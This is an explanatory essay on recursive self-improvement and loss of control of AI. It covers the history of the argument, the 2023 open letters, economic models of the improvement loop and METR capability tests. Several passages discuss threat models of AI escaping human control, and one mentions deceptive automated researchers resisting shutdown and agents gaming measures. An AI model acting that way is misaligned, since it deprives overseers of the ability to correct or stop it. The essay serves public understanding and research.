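# Self-Improving and Uncontrollable AI: Hype or Near-Term Risk?

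## What the two sides claim

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use AI to do it. Some researchers and company leaders expect this to become a loop in which each generation of systems builds a better one with less human help, until progress is too fast for anyone to supervise and people lose control of the resulting systems. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies joined a public call to slow development, according to the Associated Press in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Other researchers regard the prospect as speculation or advertising, and want attention on the damage AI does now.

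### The basic terms

Most of the systems in dispute are language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, define these as systems trained to predict which character, word or longer string is likely to come next in a text. Developers then train the model further. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes the method behind many recent gains in mathematics and programming. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. An agent is a model that developers have set up to work toward a goal in many steps, with tools for tasks such as running code or browsing the web.

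Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better still. Definitions vary widely in how much of the work AI must do. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including loops whose gains soon fizzle out. According to Fortune, some companies count any AI contribution to improving models, while others count only full autonomy. So one person can say that recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, another that nobody has achieved it, and both can be right. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used the strict definition in late 2025, writing that the field had only reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (quoted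 in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*).

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that each round of progress comes faster than the last. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A fast take-off is a transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days, months or about a year.

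The danger comes from misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the subject, argued under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice" that a powerful system with other goals could, without any ill will, take the scarce resources people need to live. People can still repair misalignment while they keep control. Loss of control is a state in which they can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes.

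### From Good to Bostrom

The worry long predates language models. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could do the same again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that many later quotations of the passage omit.

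Good wanted the ultraintelligent machine to be built. His paper claims that "the survival of man" depends on building one early, according to a page of quotations at organism.earth, and he thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument did not depend on the date, and people still make it today.

The weak point in Good's argument is his claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if a machine can design a better machine, it is unclear how much better the new one will be and how much harder the next improvement will be. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) made this the central problem and illustrated it with a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, one neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number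 of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below one. The first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes.

For AI, *k* stands loosely for how much further improvement each improvement buys. Yudkowsky sketches three outcomes:

- **Fizzle** (*k* below one). Easy discoveries run out so quickly that millions of geniuses in software achieve little more than one would.
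- **Combustion** (*k* just above one). AI adds to growth much as new workers and inventions always have. The world economy speeds up, perhaps enormously, but people get some chance to react.
- **Explosion** (*k* well above one, with short delays). An AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's computers, and so improves without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

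Yudkowsky defends the third position. The second is roughly that of the economist Robin Hanson, as Yudkowsky reads him. The two debated the question in the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" is slang for a fast take-off. They disagree about the return on research effort, an empirical quantity that can't be determined from Good's reasoning alone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the danger at length in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the summary of his and Yudkowsky's position in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, an AI begins to improve itself rapidly once it passes some threshold, and from then on its creators can no longer change its goals. On this view, fast progress becomes an existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) because any goals that are wrong at that point stay wrong.

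More recent versions of the argument don't depend on a sharp threshold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives more mundane reasons for concern: AI capabilities could speed up more than safety research or public understanding does, bigger jumps between models would leave less chance to learn from the failures of models of intermediate capability, and one misaligned system that helps build its successors could corrupt all of them.

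### The stochastic parrots paper

The opposing tradition grew out of the study of language models already in use. The linguist Emily Bender wrote a paper with Timnit Gebru and other colleagues on whether language models had grown too big. Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she announced that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper. Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021) recounts the episode.

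Bender and colleagues argued that a language model stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) In their view, the training data contain only the form of language, not what speakers meant to do with it, so readers supply the meaning they find in the output, as people do with any fluent text.

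Most of the paper concerns harms that were already occurring. By one estimate, an unusually energy-intensive training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. GPT-2's developers gathered its training text by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men, so the model learned from an unrepresentative sample of people. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned "good morning" in a Facebook post into "attack them".

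The term "stochastic parrot" has become a poor guide to what the technology can do. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), a philosopher who is himself sceptical about imminent superintelligence, cites the proof in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* and adds that a responsible sceptic no longer dismisses today's systems as stochastic parrots. But much of Bender and colleagues' argument about harm holds even if the term is wrong. For example, the police can arrest the wrong man over a bad translation whether or not the software understands Arabic. Their paper became the founding text of one side in the debate over self-improving AI, although it does not discuss self-improvement.

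### The clash of 2023

That argument broke out in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to step in if the laboratories refused. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the textbook author Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The risks it listed included propaganda, lost jobs and nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its first footnote cites both the stochastic parrots paper and Bostrom's book.

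Gebru, Bender and colleagues did not welcome the letter's citation of their paper. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They traced the letter to longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, and said they would rather discuss exploited workers, data taken without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They insisted that responsibility belongs to the people who build these systems, never to the "artifacts". Their co-author Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

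Some of this criticism was unfair. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, but its signatories had asked about propaganda and automated jobs and had called for legal liability when AI causes harm. The critics were right that the letter leaves out exploited workers and appropriated data.

In mid-May, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had spoken publicly about the dangers, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, cautioned against "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science". A second declaration, one sentence long, followed two weeks later. It states that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and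 Anthropic as signatories. In the same release, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also asked for action on misuse and misinformation.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) responded at once in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much sooner. They also argued that if the company leaders who signed believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres that day. If the leaders instead believed the danger depended on a further scientific advance that nobody could foresee, then, the paper argued, harms already under way were more urgent.

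The second half of that dilemma depends on self-improving AI being far off, and it is weaker than it was. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, quotes Anthropic's warning that self-improving systems "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". The first half is as strong as before, because companies that issue such warnings still run their data centres.

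At the end of June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, objected that people can worry about two things at once. They also argued that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and they offered that rate as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the species. Price had signed the pause letter, but the reply takes no side on how likely catastrophe is. If their reasoning holds, a critic who wants to drop the subject has to show that the risk is minute, not just that catastrophe is unlikely.

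### Four claims inside one warning

Much of the shouting in 2023 was between people answering different questions. The warning contains at least four claims:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up feeds on itself, so that faster research yields AI that makes research faster again.
3. The resulting systems escape human control.
4. All this happens within a few years.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, accepts the first claim but not the others. He told Fortune that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have AI train and improve new AI have brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. He thinks the fear rests largely on the idea that a runaway superintelligence will emerge from this process. Someone who expects the gains to stay modest has no reason, based on self-improvement alone, to expect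 an escape or to predict when one would happen.

Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI at Stanford University, gives two reasons why the second claim might fail even though the first holds. Yang told Schlak in June 2026 that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and that the AI is still poor at judging its own results. If the AI cannot tell a good change from a bad one, the loop may stop after a single cycle. Salvaggio adds that continued improvement needs variety, but many copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas.

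People could also lose control of systems that human engineers had built at an ordinary pace, which would make the third claim true and the second false. Or an explosion could happen while the people supervising it can still stop it. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five, so someone who believes AI can improve itself can still doubt that it will happen soon.

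Each claim answers to its own kind of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Measurements inside AI companies; comparisons of researchers working with and without AI | Researchers produce more code but no better models |
| The speed-up feeds on itself | Economic models of the returns on research; whether progress keeps quickening as AI takes over more of the work | Each improvement costs more effort than the last one saved |
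| The systems escape control | Behaviour in tests and real incidents; how well monitoring and shutdown work | Systems stay correctable as they grow more capable |
| It happens within a few years | Trends in what AI can do; the track records of forecasters; how fast earlier technologies spread | Trends flatten, or long delays separate invention from use |

Evidence for one of the four claims can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. According to Williams, the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, with AI probably behind most of the gain. This strongly supports the first claim but does not support the third. The record of harm from AI in use does not settle any of the four, but it matters for deciding what deserves money and attention first.

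### Three meanings of "hype"

The word "hype" also needs defining, because people use it to mean that the warning is false, that it is exaggerated, or that someone is promoting it for gain.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) separates denial that AI poses a danger from doubt about how large the danger is. The paper sets out to rebut both groups, and Yampolskiy signed the pause letter, so it is not neutral, but the distinction is useful. Someone who calls the warning false has to refute one of the four claims outright, for instance by showing that returns on AI research shrink too fast for any loop to sustain itself. Calling it exaggerated requires less proof. Williams accepts that AI is moving in the direction described but doubts the speed and the scale. So do adherents of the normal technology view, who expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did,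 and to stay under human control. Williams also grants that none of the sceptical arguments is conclusive, and that the possibility of being wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

The accusation about gain differs because it concerns the speaker. In the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023), the columnist Brian Merchant argues that for someone in the position of OpenAI's Sam Altman, "apocalyptic doomsaying about the terrifying power of AI serves your marketing strategy". Lazar and colleagues suspected a different benefit, regulation that would entrench the companies asking for it. The relevant evidence is which speakers profit, what rules they lobby for, and whether they give the same warning when it is against their interests.

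A company can profit from a true warning, so proving a motive would not refute any of the four claims. But it would give readers less reason to trust anything that rests on the speaker's word, such as Clune's odds. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that raised more than 650 million dollars within a few months to build what the odds are about, so a reader may reasonably discount them. Considering motives can also make a warning more credible, as with Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and said he did so to speak freely about the dangers.

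## Economic models of the self-improvement loop

The second of the four claims is that faster research yields AI that makes research faster again. Economists can write this loop as an equation. Charles Jones published a version in 1995, before anyone applied it to AI, to explain how research drives growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from Jones's model and then lets software replace the researchers. The model can't predict the future, but it identifies which numbers two people must disagree about if only one of them expects an intelligence explosion.

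### The growth model and its threshold

Let *A* stand for the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If new methods reach the same capability with half the training compute, *A* has doubled. A simple measure of this kind is the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text. By that measure, *A* rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

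In the model, *A* grows at this rate:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

*R* is research input, currently people, and *c* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress changes when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress; if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0, the thousandth discovery is as easy as the first. If β is 1, the same team's growth rate halves every time *A* doubles.

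So a team of fixed size slows down whenever β is above zero, and the history of technology fits this pattern. Bloom and colleagues, cited in *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), found that research effort rose and research productivity fell across a range of industries, products and firms. Industries kept progress steady by increasing their effort.

Growth in technology (*A*) holds steady only if research effort (*R*) grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. This happens when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *R*. The two exponents are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to measure because it equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort has to grow 20% a year to keep a technology improving by 10% a year, λ/β is about one half.

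Now let AI do the research. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so suppose that *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, and progress accelerates without further outside help. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. The ratio λ/β plays roughly the same role as *k* in Yudkowsky's reactor, with progress accelerating when it is above 1.

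### Computers for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas by training models, and better software can increase the number of researchers without increasing the number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

Economists often combine two inputs in what they call the Cobb-Douglas form:

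*R* = labour^α × compute^(1 − α)

Here α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, is labour's share. If α is one half, doubling the researchers but not the chips raises research input by only 41%. If labour rises in proportion to *A* and compute stays fixed, research input rises as *A*^α, and the condition for acceleration becomes αλ/β > 1.

If a company spends its budget efficiently, α equals labour's share of the spending, so α can be roughly estimated from that share. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of training models. If α is a third, λ/β would have to be above 3.

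Even so, the Cobb-Douglas form favours an explosion, because enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, published in World Commerce Review, uses the same form for the work of AI and humans, and acknowledges that it rules out a bottleneck in the tasks only humans can do.

If instead labour can't replace compute at all, research input equals whichever of the two is scarcer. Once chips run short, adding more AI researchers has no effect. *R* stays flat, and any β above zero makes progress slow down, whatever the value of λ. A company could then accelerate only by getting more chips, which have to be manufactured.

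Real research presumably lies between these cases. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate where, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. The data were unlikely to settle the question, because none of the four companies had a large number of automated researchers held back by a shortage of chips. The severity of a bottleneck can also change. The World Commerce Review article finds that if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, this can offset the drag from the tasks that remain.

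### A worked example

Set β at 1 and keep the stock of chips fixed. Every doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(αλ − 1). If αλ is 1.2, that factor is about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last. If αλ is 0.8, the factor is about 0.87, and each doubling takes about 15% more time. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| αλ | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Three doublings (8 times better) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) |
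|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% less | 16 months | 2.9 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 18 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 15% more | 21 months | 10 years |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into less than four years. The equation stops describing the world well before then, since nothing real becomes infinite.

The three rows barely differ at first. To tell them apart by the first eightfold improvement, an observer would have to distinguish 16 months from 21, with noisy measurements and no way to rerun history. An article in World Commerce Review makes a similar point about the whole economy, that if the feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth, it may take many decades to show in output.

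A loop below the threshold can't cause a runaway, but progress can still be very fast, because in practice the stock of chips isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply is growing about 3.3-fold a year. The strength of the loop is *s* = αλ/β. If compute keeps growing at a steady rate and *s* is below 1, *A* eventually grows 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it would with a fixed number of researchers. That is twice as fast when *s* is 0.5 and five times as fast when *s* is 0.8. Progress can therefore speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work than the last, as *From Grind to Grasp* also describes.

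### Estimates from the history of software

Before companies had AI agents worth measuring, researchers estimated the exponents in their models from historical data. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI take-off was an early formal attempt. A reader's summary of it in the LessWrong discussion *the ai explosion might never happen* starts with the expectation that AI will contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributes to the broader economy.

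Erdil and colleagues (2024) and Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated how easily software and AI methods had improved in the past. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both found that the stock of existing ideas doesn't speed up discovery enough to sustain acceleration by itself. β is above zero in AI, as it is in farming and semiconductors, so any acceleration has to come from AI doing the research.

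Eth and Davidson also argue, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that shortly after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers now. This jump would speed up progress even if the self-improvement loop were too weak to sustain itself, but the size of the gain would depend on how weak the loop was.

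If the number of researchers in the worked example suddenly rises a hundredfold, *A* improves about threefold before progress returns to its old pace when αλ is 0.2, and a hundred-million-fold when αλ is 0.8. The second figure is unrealistic, since researchers would surely run out of chips for useful experiments long before reaching it. Still, outcomes below the threshold can range from a brief burst to something most people would call an explosion.

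### A calibration from 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Parker Whitfill, Tom Cunningham and seven other economists study self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress in AI capabilities keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or chips. Whitfill and Cunningham presented the paper in a July 2026 note for the evaluation group METR (2026).

They don't assume that research input rises in proportion to *A*. They break that step into two, so that the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

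1. The return to research, λ/β. They take *A* to triple each year and research effort, counting both staff and experiment compute, to triple as well. That puts the ratio at about 1.
2. The capability that a better *A* buys. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines many benchmarks. On past trends, a doubling of *A* is worth about 4.5 points.
3. The research effort that each extra point adds. For this they have "almost no evidence".

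They therefore calculate how much each point must raise research effort for the loop to sustain itself. Doubling *A* adds 4.5 points, which must in turn double research effort, and that takes roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research as a whole 15% more productive.

The true figure has probably been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that they did research about four times as fast with AI as without it. That is a gain of 9% a point, compounded over 16 points. The economists think the staff very likely overestimated the speedup. On these inputs, the loop was at best a little over half as strong as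 it needed to be.

The missing number, the effect of capability on research effort, can also be estimated from company budgets. It should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how well a more capable model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. The paper puts this factor between 0.15 and 0.3, based on a 2023 study of much older models. For the loop to sustain itself, running AI researchers would have to take up about half of all research spending if the factor is 0.3, and slightly more than all of it, which is impossible, if the factor is 0.15. Companies don't publish this share, and the economists think it is still low.

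But the calibration is fragile. In another of the paper's estimates, *A* improves tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, λ/β is about 2, the threshold drops to about 7% a point, and at 9% the loop would already sustain itself. New data could also push the result the other way. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than the paper assumes.

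The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful to researchers, so the latest points may well be worth more. In the METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their level of confidence seems right, because the result reverses when one input changes within its published range.

### Naam's estimate and the replies

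The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam is more confident that the loop is weak. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) writes that, according to the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

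The caption to Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the paper by Cunningham and colleagues as its model. If the model is the same, Naam's shortfall of five to ten times must come from different inputs, since the paper's is less than two. Plausible inputs can produce a shortfall that large. The fourfold uplift is staff's own estimate for their work, and labour is only part of research. If labour counts for a third and chips for the rest, making workers four times as fast makes research only about 1.6 times as fast, and the loop is about five times too weak. With a twofold uplift, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, it is about eleven times too weak.

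So Naam's range is a reasonable reading of the recent past, and perhaps a better one than the paper's headline comparison, which the paper treats as an upper limit. Both put the loop below the threshold, but they differ in how much it would speed up progress. At a little over half the required strength, the loop would eventually more than double the pace of progress while compute kept growing. At a fifth or a tenth of the required strength, it would add 25% or less to the pace.

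The economics blogger Noah Smith lists Naam's other arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026): AI can still automate only short stretches of the research process, faster progress will take exponentially more chips and money, and there is no sign yet that progress has sped up. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, disagree with Naam on the last point but not on the conclusion. They find that AI progress has accelerated while each unit of it has cost more, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find.

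One reply is that all these estimates are based on past data. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If each point of capability keeps raising productivity more than the one before, even a fivefold shortfall could close. METR's November estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, most of which it attributes to AI, is also evidence against the claim that nothing has sped up. But it doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, because a useful tool speeds up the company that adopts it whether or not the tool can keep improving itself.

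Another objection is that the shape of a capability curve depends on the units. On past trends, each ECI point takes about 17% more training compute than the one before. A chart of ECI points against research spending would therefore flatten, as if the field were running out of ideas, even if the technology were improving exponentially. A chart of *A* on a logarithmic scale would show the same progress as a straight line. Concluding from the curve's shape that progress is running out or about to explode therefore requires justifying the choice of units first. The threshold does not depend on this choice, because rescaling capability changes the second and third numbers in the product by amounts that cancel out.

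The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further than any of these replies. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI that is good at AI research to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single year. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went within a few years from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. This comparison shows how quickly AI can master a field once it can practise on checkable problems. It is weak evidence about β, because AI could master research even if further research yielded little progress.

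### "Lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, accepts that AI now helps to build AI but does not expect a fast take-off. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects in March 2026, he argues that the more agents and chips a company adds, the more effort it wastes. He expects progress to look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. He points to three kinds of friction.

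The first is that AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can lower a model's error on one test, but top researchers make many ideas work together, and people don't always find a model with a lower error more useful. During Lambert's doctorate, there was great excitement about "AutoML", software that would design models automatically, but it never changed his job.

Patel has a decent answer to part of this, which is that progress on a narrow measure can spread. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to work for text and images generally. A study he commissioned of the data and model designs used between 2019 and 2026 also found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs did. Most of the gain from data came from better filtering and synthetic text,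 which is ordinary machine-learning work that AI could plausibly take over. Patel's critic Cindy Wu replies that the hard part is choosing a measure that agents can't game. Patel's list of good measures only partly answers her objection.

Lambert's second friction is that each extra agent adds less than the last. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fifth of a project can't be sped up, the whole project can never go more than five times as fast, no matter how fast the rest becomes. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents and something from running thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

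Cunningham and colleagues derive "growth spurts" from the same arithmetic. If two steps of training use equal amounts of compute and AI reduces one step's compute to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. The loop can look self-sustaining while the easy step is improving, then stall when that step yields no further gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples by picking the low-hanging ones.

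A METR test from July 2026 provides a little direct evidence for this. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from spending on human labour. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, with models that developers have since surpassed.

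A later result weakens the part of the second friction that concerns coordination, Lambert's claim that a company with 10,000 AI workers in a data centre would find it "nearly impossible to channel all of them at one problem". Six months after Lambert wrote this, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and they solved it in the 88 hours that Patel mentions, according to Live Science. The result doesn't affect Lambert's point about chips, because mathematicians don't need to train models to test a proof.

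His third friction is organisational. People decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing, and he doubts they will give it all to an unattended experiment. He calls this a small drag on progress, but thinks it should reassure people who worry about loss of control. That reassurance depends on managers choosing to stay involved, and competition could change their minds.

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects a human bottleneck to last for a different reason. He argues that companies can hand AI any task they understand well enough to specify, but that people will keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He thinks this is good because it leaves points where people can check what AI is doing. He wants regulators to focus on the fully closed loop. In the growth model's terms, he denies that research input will ever rise in proportion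 to *A* while people do any essential part of the work.

### Limits of the models

All these calculations take their exponents from a period when people did nearly all the research. Nobody knows whether the same exponents will hold when AI does the research. Copies of a single model may duplicate each other's work more than people do, which would lower λ, or they may share every result immediately, which would raise it. The exponents could also change over time, so a loop could pass the threshold one year and fall below it the next.

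The equation also leaves out delay. It assumes every improvement feeds into research immediately, but developers have to train, test and deploy a new model before it can help with the next one. Toby Ord focuses on this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and shows that growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if the time each loop takes falls rapidly toward zero. In the worked example with αλ at 1.2, the twenty-first doubling takes about eleven days. If a company needs two months to train and check a model, actual growth cannot follow the equation that far. Ord also identifies a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so a runaway loop need not look like the top row of the table.

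A single number for software quality also hides differences between large and small models. Gundlach and colleagues found that better methods have helped large models more. They estimate that *A* for the main stage of training grew 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If this is inherent to the methods, a company that stops adding training compute would see its software progress stall too, however many AI researchers it had. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to keep getting more chips. With a fixed supply of chips, they or their AI successors might look for different methods.

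The loop also requires only that AI get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to take off first in fields where computers can check the answers, such as programming and mathematics, than across everything that matters to the economy. In a second loop, better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips, but they expect this loop to run more slowly and leave it out of their calibration.

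The exponents don't measure the resulting systems' goals or whether people can stop them. Obedient and deceptive automated researchers would produce the same growth curve, at least until someone tried to shut the deceptive ones down. The exponents matter for loss of control because they affect how much time people have to examine the systems. At αλ = 1.2, people who had six months to do this during the first doubling would have less than two during the tenth.

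## Tests of what current AI models can and cannot do

The growth models assume that AI can do research, but economists have little evidence on how much each improvement in an AI model contributes to research. Tests of current AI models provide some evidence, and the results are very uneven. In autumn 2026, AI settled questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, while some of the newest models did no better than chance at identifying which of two research proposals experts preferred.

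### Time horizons

The best-known chart of AI progress, from METR, shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who thinks the chart is many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter a great deal.

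METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and a program scores the results.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's successes and failures.

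If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

A model has a 50% chance of success when the task length *t* equals its horizon *h*. The number *b* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

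The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do, not how long it can work unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

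| Model | Added to METR's chart | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR changed its set of tasks along the way, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the growth is far too large for that to explain. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown 3.3-fold a year. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, citing The Information for both this figure and the one for GPT-6 Astra. A LessWrong post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had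 already reported the tenfold pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

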